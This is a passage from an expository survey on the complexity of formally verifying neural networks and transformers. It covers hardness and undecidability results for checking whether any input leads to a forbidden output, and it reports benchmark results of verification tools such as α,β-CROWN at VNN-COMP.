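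g(z) = 480/(z + 4) − 300/(z + 3) − 20

This gives 0, 1 and 0 for z = 0, 1 and 2. Each fraction comes from a head whose weights add up to z + 4 or z + 3. Softmax can't give the other positions a weight of exactly zero, but very small weights keep the total error below 1/8. The network uses two heads for each edge to count the cut edges, then compares the count with K − ½. After scaling, the margin for a graph with m edges is at least 3/(8000m). For 100 edges this bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the network uses no large numbers.

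Feng and Stiller adapt this device from work on what a single layer can compute. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that some yes-or-no functions of n bits need at least about 2ⁿ/n² heads in one layer.

These reductions need position information. Without it, the output of one attention layer with a fixed query depends only on how many times each token occurs. A text of N binary tokens has only N + 1 possible counts, so we can try them all, however many heads there are.

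### Two layers with one head each

A head computes a separate weighted average at every position, using that position's own query, so one head can replace many if a second layer collects the results. Feng and Stiller add two fixed scratch tokens for every pair of points in the graph, placed after the tokens for the points themselves. If the pair is an edge, the first layer computes −0.3/(z + 3) at one scratch position and 0.48/(z + 4) at the other. The two results add up to 0.021 if the edge is cut and 0.020 if it isn't. Pairs without an edge contribute nothing. At the last position, the second layer's head averages all the scratch positions with equal weight, and the readout compares that average with a threshold.

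A triangle has three points and three edges, so it needs six scratch positions. Putting one point in a group of its own cuts two edges. Apart from tiny errors, the scratch results add up to 0.021 + 0.021 + 0.020 = 0.062, so the average over the six positions is about 0.01033. For K = 2 the threshold is 0.0615/6 = 0.01025, which the average exceeds, so the network leaks. For K = 3 the threshold is 0.0625/6 ≈ 0.01042, which no text can reach because no division cuts all three edges of a triangle.

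Verification is thus coNP-complete for two attention layers with one head each, even without feed-forward layers or normalisation. The method for one head fails because the values in the second layer depend on pairs of tokens. For a graph with 100 points, the text has 10,004 tokens and the margin is still above 3 × 10⁻⁸. Since the margin shrinks only polynomially in the number of points n, the result also holds when softmax is computed with rounded numbers whose length grows with log n.

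Feng and Stiller agree that the reduction doesn't show hardness for any fixed trained model, and one could object that nobody would build the network it uses. But that network differs from the one for a graph without edges only in two columns of one key matrix and a bias in the readout. Such small changes resemble the low-rank updates that developers use to fine-tune language models, although here they come from a formula rather than from training.

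If a model can write intermediate tokens before it answers, one fixed network is enough to make verification hard. Feng and Stiller construct a transformer that takes as its prompt a formula followed by truth values for its variables. The transformer writes out the steps of evaluating the formula and ends with a leak token if the values satisfy it. For a given formula, proving that no truth values lead to the leak token is coNP-complete. This network uses an idealised attention that averages over the positions with the highest score.

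### Short windows before one global head

More layers don't always make verification hard. Suppose the earlier layers are local, so that each position attends only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it, and only the last layer attends to the whole text. After ℓ local layers, the vector at a position depends on at most

R = 1 + ℓ(w − 1)

tokens. With three layers and w = 3, R is 7.

Feng and Stiller extend the one-head method to this case. The algorithm moves along the text and stores the last R − 1 tokens. Each new token completes a window of R tokens, which determines one term of A + βB. A dynamic program then finds the best total over all texts. The algorithm repeats this for every possible final window, because that window determines the query. The local layers can contain feed-forward networks and normalisation, because the algorithm only runs them on each window.

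The running time grows as the vocabulary size raised to a power proportional to R. For a fixed vocabulary, this is polynomial in the text's length if R grows no faster than the logarithm of that length. When R = 7, a vocabulary of two tokens gives 128 windows, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 8 × 10³², so the method is not practical for language models.

A variant of the MAX-CUT construction with one local layer shows that verification is coNP-complete when the window size R is the square root, or any other fixed root, of the text's length. When R grows faster than the logarithm of the length but slower than any fixed root, Feng and Stiller prove a lower bound only under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the complexity remains open.

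### Vectors that vary continuously

In robustness questions, the vectors vary within a ball or box instead of coming from a list of tokens. If the query is fixed, clearing the denominator still works. To test whether a head's output can exceed λ, Ataei checks whether the sum of exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) can be positive, where sⱼ is the score of token j and hⱼ is its value. Each term can again be maximised separately, and repeating the test for different λ gives the worst output to any accuracy.

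If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. In Ataei's proof, the score that isn't fixed at zero is

s = (the sum of all uᵢQᵢⱼu′ⱼ) / T

where u comes from the query, u′ comes from the key, and every entry of both lies between −1 and 1. The matrix Q encodes a graph, and T is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The head's output is σ(s), so the worst output comes from the largest score.

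If we hold all entries but one fixed, s is a linear function of the remaining entry, so we can move that entry to at least one of −1 and 1 without lowering s. Some best input therefore contains only −1s and 1s. The ReLU proofs needed gadgets to exclude values in between, but here the product of query and key ensures that such values can't give a larger s. For a suitable Q, the largest value of the sum is four times the largest number of edges in the graph that can be cut by splitting its vertices into two groups.

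This is consistent with the easy case of one head and listed tokens, where the query has a short list of candidates and we can try each one. A box in d dimensions, however, has 2ᵈ corners, and any of them might produce the worst query.

NP-hardness may understate the difficulty of the exact question. Wurm describes a general pattern for piecewise linear networks in which reachability stays in NP when unknowns are multiplied only by constants, but can become ∃ℝ-hard when two unknowns are multiplied together. Wurm proves this for uncertain weights, not for attention. For softmax attention, the construction that multiplies numbers through exponentials already suggested ∃ℝ-hardness, but a simpler construction avoids exponentials. If a head attends to two positions with scores uv and 1 and values 1 and 0, its output is ½ exactly when the scores are equal, which means uv = 1. We can use one such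 head for each product constraint and put the sums u + v = w into the input condition. This expresses the restricted ∃ℝ-complete problem used for squaring units, so exact reachability should be ∃ℝ-hard for a single softmax layer with two positions, although this is an inference and not a published theorem.

The upper bound depends on how the network computes its attention weights. *Smoothing the gap between NP and ER* (2019) proves that a problem is in ∃ℝ if a polynomial-time algorithm that calculates with exact real numbers can check its "yes" answers. A transformer with sparsemax and ReLU uses only arithmetic and comparisons, so its exact reachability problem is in ∃ℝ. The construction above also works with sparsemax, which would make that problem ∃ℝ-complete. Softmax needs exponentials, which those algorithms don't have as an operation, and no comparable upper bound is known for it.

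Allowing a small tolerance should bring the problem back to NP. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, consider "there is" statements whose variables have bounded ranges. Their algorithm may answer either that a statement is true or that a slightly stricter version is false, for example one with x > δ in place of x > 0. The problem is then NP-complete, even if the statements contain products and exponentials.

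Gao and colleagues also require that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute each whole expression. This matters for deep networks because nesting many functions can make such computation impossible, as with repeated squaring. Softmax attention seems to meet the condition. Its weights add up to one, so a head's output is never longer than its longest value vector, and vector size grows by at most a bounded factor per layer. For a transformer without layer normalisation, the number of digits needed for a rounded input then grows at most roughly with the square of the number of layers. Under these assumptions a rounded input is a short certificate, though this is again an inference and not a theorem about transformers.

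The problem remains NP-hard with a tolerance δ when δ is part of the question, because the worst outputs for "yes" and "no" instances in Ataei's reduction differ by at least 0.19/T, and T is only polynomially large. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute even a much coarser upper bound, one that exceeds the worst output by at most 1/200 of the output's range. This holds even for heads with two tokens and one varying score, which ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2.

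## What happens when the input can be of any length?

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, so a verifier can always finish by solving one linear program for every activation pattern. For texts of a fixed length, the verifier can run the network on every possible text. But a transformer applies the same weights to a text of ten tokens as to one of ten million, so a search through texts of every length would never finish. Even if every text of up to a million tokens is harmless, a longer one may not be. For several standard models of the transformer, no algorithm can always decide whether a harmful text of any length exists.

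### The emptiness problem

To study this, researchers treat a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects texts. It reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and accepts if a chosen output at the last position is positive. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the transformer rejects every text. As with verification and reachability, the complexity classes below refer to the opposite question, whether it accepts at least one text.

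Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) explain in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* how ordinary verification tasks lead to this problem. Suppose a transformer should accept a text only if every key from some list is immediately followed by a value from another list. We can build a check for this rule into the transformer, so that the new version accepts the rule-breaking texts that the original accepts, and no others. The original follows the rule exactly when the new version accepts nothing.

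A program can run the transformer on all texts in order of length. If the transformer accepts some text, the program will eventually find it. Otherwise, the program will run forever unless it is given a length beyond which it can stop looking. An algorithm that computes such a length from the transformer's description would therefore decide emptiness. Conversely, an algorithm that decides emptiness would let us compute such a length. There are only finitely many transformers of a given size, so we could discard those that accept no text, find the shortest text that each of the others accepts, and take the length of the longest of these texts. The difficulty of the problem therefore depends on how long the shortest accepted text can be.

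Bollig proves that, with inputs of unlimited length, emptiness is undecidable even for recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers. The proof stores a whole string of bits in one number p, which becomes p/2 when the next bit is 0 and p/2 + ½ when it is 1. Starting from 0, the bits 1, 0, 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Two such numbers can store the translations of one text into bits under two different tables. Deciding whether some text has the same translation under both tables is Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve for every pair of tables. This proof needs at least one binary digit for every token, whereas the proofs for transformers need far fewer.

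### A tiling puzzle

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability for transformers with hard attention by using a tiling puzzle. The puzzle gives a finite set of tile types, with rules for which types may be side by side and which may be one below the other. The tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The puzzle also fixes the first and last tiles, and asks whether we can complete the triangle with some number of rows. The rows can describe the successive states of a Turing machine's tape, with rules that make each row follow from the one above, so that we can complete the triangle exactly when the machine stops. No algorithm can decide whether every Turing machine stops, so no algorithm can solve all such puzzles.

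To turn a puzzle into a transformer, we use one token for each tile type and write the triangle as a text, row by row. The rows occupy positions 1, 2–3, 4–6, 7–10 and so on. The transformer should accept a text only if it is a correct solution, so it has to compare neighbouring tiles. The neighbour on the right is at the next position, but the distance to the tile below grows with each row. For example, position 5 is the second tile of the third row, and the tile below it is three positions later, at position 8.

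A head can attend to any such position t by giving each position j the score −|t − j|, which is highest at j = t. The scalar product of query and key gives t − j, and a small ReLU network inside the scoring function turns this into −|t − j|. Hard attention then puts all the weight on position t. The position code at position i contains the numbers i and 1 + 2 + … + i, from which two layers compute the row and column. A third layer uses three heads to compare each tile with its neighbours, and a fourth passes any violation to the last position.

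The number of binary digits needed in this construction grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For a text of a million tokens, the sum 1 + 2 + … + i has at most 39 binary digits. The problem therefore stays undecidable even if the number of bits the transformer may use grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

Real transformers use softmax, though, and their position codes don't contain sums like 1 + 2 + … + i. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax transformers have the same problem.

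### Letter frequencies and Hilbert's tenth problem

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers and one head in each, even without position codes. These transformers also don't use masking, which hides some positions from others, usually the later ones from the earlier ones. Their output can therefore depend only on how many times each token occurs.

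The construction sets the query and key matrices to zero. All scores are then zero, so softmax gives each of the N positions the weight 1/N, and the exponential has no effect. If the vector at each position has a 1 in the entry for its own token and 0 elsewhere, the average of these vectors is the list of token frequencies. For example, the text xxxyy with an end marker has N = 6, so after the first layer every position holds 3/6 for x, 2/6 for y and 1/6 for the end marker.

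The second layer multiplies frequencies. To square the frequency of y, each position with the token y keeps the number 2/6, and every other position replaces it with 0. A ReLU can do this, since

ReLU(f − (1 − t))

is f if t = 1 and 0 if t = 0, for any f between 0 and 1. Here f is the frequency, and t is the entry that shows whether the position's own token is y. Two of the six positions keep 2/6, so their average is 4/36. The same steps give 9/36 for x and 1/36 for the end marker.

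Now let x and y stand for the number of times each token occurs, and let p = x² − 2y² − 1. A weighted sum of the three squares gives p/N², which for this text is (9 − 8 − 1)/36 = 0. A few more ReLUs compute the final output

(1 − |p|)/N²

Since p is a whole number, this is positive only if p = 0. The text xxxyy gives 1/36, so the transformer accepts it. The text xxyy has p = −5 and N = 5, which gives −4/25, so the transformer rejects it.

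The transformer thus accepts a text exactly when its counts solve the equation x² − 2y² = 1. We can exclude the solution x = 1, y = 0 by also requiring y ≥ 1. The next solutions are (3, 2), (17, 12) and (99, 70), with text lengths of 5, 29 and 169. Changing the coefficient from 2 to 61 makes the shortest accepted text almost two billion tokens long, because the smallest solution with a positive y is then x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

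Mathematicians have a method for finding the smallest solution to equations of this kind, so a verifier could handle these two transformers. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no such algorithm exists. Since every polynomial equation can be translated into a transformer in this way, no algorithm can decide emptiness for all such transformers.

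Equations of higher degree don't need more layers. To express x³, for example, we add tokens u and v and require their counts to satisfy u = x² and v = u · x. Both conditions are quadratic, and two layers can check any number of quadratic conditions at once. The proof needs two layers. With one layer of average-hard attention, which averages over all positions that tie for the highest score, a transformer can only check linear inequalities between counts, and emptiness is decidable. It is not known whether emptiness is decidable for one layer of softmax attention.

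These networks are hand-built, but training can produce something similar. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on new texts of up to 500 tokens and between 94% and 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. The undecidability proof requires more, because its counts must be exact at every length.

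### What rounding changes

Exact counts need more digits as the input grows, but a computer usually gives every number the same number of bits. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether emptiness is decidable depends on where the rounding happens. The paper studies transformers with masking that lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If attention is exact and everything outside it has a fixed number of bits, emptiness is undecidable with two layers.

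These transformers can compare sums of counts but can't multiply counts, so the text itself has to spell out the multiplication. For 3 · 2 = 6 it is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

where capital letters are separate tokens. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's has to equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's have to be equal. Together with some checks on the order of the tokens, this forces each y to come with exactly three z's, so two y's mean six z's. Every check is a linear comparison of counts up to the current position, which masked attention can compute. A longer text joins one such piece for each equation in a system, and Hilbert's tenth problem again makes emptiness undecidable.

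If attention rounds as well, the transformer can no longer count without limit. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/256. A head that attends equally to 1,000 positions should give each a weight of 0.001, which rounds to zero. Yang and colleagues prove that the shortest accepted text is then at most exponentially long in the size of the transformer, so a verifier can try all texts up to that length. The bound can't be much lower in general, because a single layer with p bits can accept exactly the texts that contain at least 2ᵖ a's.

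Yang and colleagues studied learning rather than verification. They asked how long the training texts must be before a learner can identify the right network from all others of the same size. Two networks may agree on all short texts and differ on a long one, so this is again a question about the shortest text with a given property. With exact attention, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function. Testing such a network up to a length chosen by formula is therefore not enough, since for some networks the formula will give too short a length.

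With rounding everywhere, the necessary length is exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, a 2026 follow-up, gives a polynomial bound if repeated parts of a text can be written with exponents. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether a natural class of networks between the two kinds has practical bounds.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also find that fixed-width arithmetic makes emptiness decidable for unmasked transformers whose position codes repeat periodically. Because the rounded numbers can take only finitely many values, a very long accepted text contains a stretch that we can cut out without changing the result. The length of the cut must be a multiple of the period so that the later tokens keep their codes. Repeated cuts leave an accepted text of at most exponential length. Guessing such a text and running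 the transformer on it takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

For fixed-width transformers with arbitrary position codes, the problem is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard. The proof uses a version of the tiling puzzle that specifies the number of rows in binary. A 20-digit binary number can specify a triangle with a million rows, or about 500 billion tiles.

### A four-bit counter

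*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head copies the value from exactly one position. If several positions tie for the highest score, the head takes the leftmost or the rightmost, as the layer's definition specifies. These transformers have no position codes, but their layers can use masking. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for them.

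Their proof starts from a counter. A small transformer can accept only texts of the form

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

in which a four-bit number counts from 0 to 15 and the letters obey some rule about neighbours. To check the counting, a head at each # has to find the previous #. Masking limits it to earlier positions, and it gives every # the same score, higher than that of any other token. The rightmost of these is the previous #. Other layers have already collected the four bits in front of each #, so the transformer can compare the old number with the new one. The new number is correct if any 1s at the end have become 0s, the next bit has changed from 0 to 1, and the other bits are the same, as in the step from 0011 to 0100.

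The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six tokens, or 96 tokens in total. With a 20-bit counter, the shortest accepted text has 2²⁰ blocks of 22 tokens, or about 23 million tokens, but the transformer is only moderately larger.

To make the text even longer, we let the counter restart at 0000 after 1111. Each pass from 0000 to 1111 is now one row of a table, and the four-bit number gives the column. A head can find the cell above the current one by giving each earlier # one point for every bit of its column number that matches. Only #s in the same column get all four points, and the rightmost of these is in the previous row, so the transformer can compare each cell with the one to its left and the one above it.

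Suppose every cell contains a binary digit, so a row of 16 cells is a 16-bit number. The neighbour rules can require each row to be one more than the row above, with an extra mark in each cell to carry the 1 from column to column. If the first row must be all zeros and the last all ones, the table needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows, and the text has about 6.3 million tokens. With an eight-bit column number, each row has 256 cells and the table has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) rows. In general, an n-bit column number gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ rows. The length of the shortest accepted text is therefore doubly exponential in n, while the size of the transformer is polynomial in n.

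In the full proof, the rows describe a Turing machine's tape, which has 2ⁿ cells. Such a machine can carry out any computation that fits in exponential memory, so the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

The problem is nevertheless decidable. Only finitely many vectors can occur, however long the text is, because a head copies one vector instead of averaging many. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what comes before and after each position. The formula is at most exponentially long, and a known algorithm decides whether some text satisfies it, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

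### Precision, masking and ties

These results may seem to conflict, since some concern transformers that look much alike. The table shows where they differ.

| Attention | Rounding | Information about order | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard, four layers | None, or more bits for longer texts | Codes with i and 1 + … + i | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | None | None | Undecidable |
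| Softmax, two layers | Outside attention only | Masking | Undecidable |
| Softmax or average-hard | Everywhere | Periodic codes | In NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or average-hard | Everywhere | Any codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard, rightmost ties | Makes no difference | Masking of later positions | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard, leftmost ties | Makes no difference | Masking of later positions | In NEXPTIME |

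In all the undecidable cases, the transformer can keep track of a position or a count of any size. A transformer with fixed-width arithmetic can't do this beyond some length, and one with unique hard attention can't turn a count into a fraction because it never averages.

How a head breaks ties explains the last two rows. If masking hides later positions, a head that breaks ties toward the rightmost position attends to the most recent # and can compare each block with the one before. A head that breaks ties toward the leftmost position always attends to the first #. It can detect that something has occurred earlier, but not what came just before, so the counter no longer works.

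The EXPSPACE result therefore applies less directly to real models than it may seem. Bergsträßer and colleagues present unique hard attention as an abstraction of transformers with fixed precision, but they note that it can do more than softmax attention with fixed precision. For masked softmax attention that rounds everywhere, the exponential bound of Yang and colleagues puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

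The hierarchy theorems of complexity theory imply that NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, even if P equals NP. They also imply that EXPSPACE-hard problems cannot be solved with polynomial memory.

For unique hard attention, this also rules out short proofs of safety. If every transformer that rejects all texts had a short certificate, an algorithm could try all possible certificates, reusing the same memory each time. It would need only polynomial memory, which is not enough to solve an EXPSPACE-hard problem. For ReLU networks, the same conclusion depends on the assumption that NP and coNP differ.

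### Writing step by step

The transformers discussed so far read a text once and give a verdict. A language model adds a token to the text, reads the longer text, adds another token, and so on. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results for transformers that don't generate tokens place them in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Transformers that can write enough intermediate tokens reach larger classes such as P. With no limit on the number of tokens, they are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine.

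Verification then becomes impossible in general, even for a single known prompt, because whether the model ever writes a certain token can depend on whether the simulated machine stops, which is undecidable. Verification is also impossible in general for a narrow ReLU network that repeatedly processes its own output.

Earlier proofs of Turing-completeness used hard attention to find the right tape cell among the generated tokens, and it is unclear how softmax could do this. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by simulating a counter machine instead. This machine has a few counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it can compute everything a Turing machine can.

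Each generated token records one step of the machine. A counter's value is the number of steps that raised it minus the number that lowered it, so it is zero after, for example, up, up, down, up, down, down. To test for zero, the transformer only has to check whether the two kinds of step are equally frequent, which attention can do by averaging.

Without position codes, this works for inputs that repeat a single letter, but not for all inputs. The counting programs behind the proof can't recognise palindromes, for instance, even with unlimited intermediate tokens. Jiang and colleagues therefore add codes that depend on the relative positions of two tokens, which makes the result hold for every input. Their model also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so attention can stay focused as the text grows.

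### What a context limit restores

Deployed language models have a context limit, the largest number of tokens they can process at once. The limit leaves only finitely many texts, so a verifier can in principle try them all, and emptiness becomes decidable for every kind of transformer whose output an algorithm can compute. But trying them all is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts.

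Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the complexity of deciding whether a transformer accepts some text of at most n tokens depends on how n is written. The problem is NP-complete if n is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if n is in binary. An accepted text is a certificate in both cases, but with n in binary it can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. The hardness proofs again use the tiling puzzle, now with a limit on the size of the triangle. They apply to hard attention with the position codes described above, while membership in the two classes requires only that the transformer runs in polynomial time.

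The unary version is more realistic for a large language model. Billions of weights take far more space to write down than a text of 100,000 tokens, so even the longest text is short compared with the description of the network. Proving that no harmful text exists is therefore in coNP, as it is for a ReLU network. Generated tokens don't change this if they count towards the limit n, because the model can then take at most n steps.

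A context limit brings the problem back to the fixed-length case, where two attention heads are enough to make verification coNP-complete. A verification proof then covers only texts within the limit, so if a developer later raises the limit from 100,000 tokens to 200,000, the longer texts are unchecked even if the weights stay the same.

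## What can verifiers do in practice despite these results?

An NP-hardness proof only needs some difficult networks, and the ones in these proofs encode formulas, graphs or Turing machines. Trained classifiers arguably look nothing like these, so worst-case hardness may matter little for them. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-complete, yet people solve instances with thousands of places. However, verifiers slow down sharply on larger trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that exact verification is becoming a bottleneck even for networks trained to be provably robust. The evidence partly supports both positions, and the way verifiers search explains why.

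### Branch and bound

The best complete verifiers use branch and bound, a search that alternates between estimating the output and splitting the problem. Call a ReLU undecided if its sum can be positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. The verifier then works as follows:

1. Compute a bound on the output over the whole input region, with straight lines in place of each undecided ReLU.
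2. If the bound rules out every forbidden output, the region is safe.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one with this ReLU on and one with it off.
4. Repeat these steps for each case.

The verifier also tests individual inputs along the way. If one of them produces a forbidden output, the search ends with the answer "unsafe".

Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, and the network computes

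y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both sums range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are undecided. The upper line for a sum s in this range is ½s + 1, and adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This bound doesn't rule out 2.5, so the verifier splits the first ReLU.

If the first ReLU is off, it contributes nothing, and the line for the second gives y ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2, so this case is safe. If the first ReLU is on, it contributes x₁ + x₂, and the bound is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This can still reach 3, so the verifier also splits the second ReLU. With both on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. These cases cover every input, so the network is safe.

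The search ended with three cases instead of four because one bound settled the first ReLU's off case without a further split. In a larger network, if a bound settles a case after 10 splits with 40 ReLUs still undecided, the verifier avoids up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. Even if the bounds never help, the search eventually splits every undecided ReLU and solves a linear program for each case, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

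α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, builds this search on the linear bounds of CROWN. It tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent (the α in its name), includes the conditions from each split in the bounds (the β), and runs on a graphics processor. It can also split the input region instead of a ReLU, for example by cutting the range of one input in half.

### The number of undecided ReLUs

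A verifier only needs to consider both cases for ReLUs that could switch between active and inactive within the input region. When most of a network's k ReLUs can't switch, the number of cases is far below the limit of 2ᵏ. How many can switch depends on the size of the input region as well as on the network.

If the absolute values of each first-layer ReLU's weights add up to 10, moving every input by up to ε can move each ReLU's weighted sum by up to 10ε. A ReLU is then undecided only if its sum at the centre of the input region lies within 10ε of zero. If the layer has 1,000 ReLUs and their sums at the centre are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 10 are undecided for ε = 0.001 and about 100 for ε = 0.01. For the same network, the maximum number of cases therefore rises from about 2¹⁰ (a thousand) to about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰).

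A tool called ReluSplitter exploits this to create difficult test questions. It rewrites a network so that the new version computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. To see how this is possible, take a sum s that always lies between 1 and 3. Its ReLU is always on and needs no split. But s also equals

2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s)

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for 220 questions about original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN answered 78% of them, the next tool 35%, and the one after that 11%. These totals don't separate the rewritten networks from the originals, so they can't show how much the rewriting costs. But the construction itself shows that difficulty isn't a property of the function alone. A verifier can struggle with one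 network and succeed with another that gives exactly the same outputs.

### From days to two minutes

Reluplex, a 2017 tool by Katz and colleagues that extends the simplex method for linear programs, also splits ReLUs but delays the splits. It starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some of the equations h = ReLU(s), then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only if its equation keeps needing repair.

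Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Some runs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

The competition still uses these networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware accounts for some of the progress, but splitting is still essential. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN-style bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 safe cases. The method has also reached commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB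 users how to run such checks, starting with release R2026a.

### Results of the yearly competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, an input region, forbidden outputs and a time limit, and a tool can answer it with a proof or a counterexample. In 2026 α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In 2025 it answered 2,575 of 2,699. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

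The overall share is a poor guide to how verifiers do on trained networks in general, because almost a third of the 2026 questions concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. The people who propose the questions also select them, and some leave out everything that plain CROWN can already prove. Results for individual groups of networks are more informative, so this table gives α,β-CROWN's answers by group, with average times for the image generators and for the image classifier VGG-16.

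| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Time per question | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 2026 | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators, 2026 | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Digits, house numbers and small photos, 2026 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Photos in 100 classes, 2026 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
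| VGG-16, 2025 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers, 2025 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

The number of weights doesn't determine the difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. In some of those questions, only one pixel can change, which probably leaves most ReLUs decided. The image generators are also large, but they have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. This agrees with the theory, since the algorithm of Froese and colleagues runs in polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

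Proofs are harder to obtain than counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of the 180 questions about the digits, house numbers and small photos. It found proofs for only 25 of the other 53, leaving 28 open. Some of those 28 may have counterexamples that no tool found.

### Formulas and trained networks

The competition also includes networks built from 3SAT formulas. Each has one hidden layer with 2n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses, the same number as in the hardness proof. The formulas are random, with 2 to 100 variables and at most five clauses per variable, so the networks have at most 700 ReLUs. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and two other tools answered all 100 questions.

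These networks were easier to verify than many trained classifiers, even though they come from the kind of construction that proves worst-case hardness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ordinary 3SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, and larger or better-chosen formulas would be much harder. But the result weakens the objection that only contrived networks are difficult, since some trained networks are too hard to verify.

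NeuralSAT, one of the three successful tools, borrows clause learning from 3SAT solvers. Suppose the search finds that ReLUs 3 and 8 can't both be on while ReLU 20 is off. The tool records a new clause ruling out this combination and skips every later case that contains it. With 50 undecided ReLUs, a clause about three of them excludes an eighth of the on-off patterns.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

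Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the outputs over a ball around each training image and penalises the network if these bounds allow a wrong label. Training then favours weights that keep the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs narrow, which tends to leave fewer ReLUs undecided. In the example with 1,000 ReLUs, halving the weights would reduce the undecided ones from 100 to 50 if the sums at the centre stayed as spread out as before. The maximum number of cases would then fall from 10³⁰ to 10¹⁵.

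For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The radius is the largest allowed change in a pixel's brightness, measured in steps of 1/255.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
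|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
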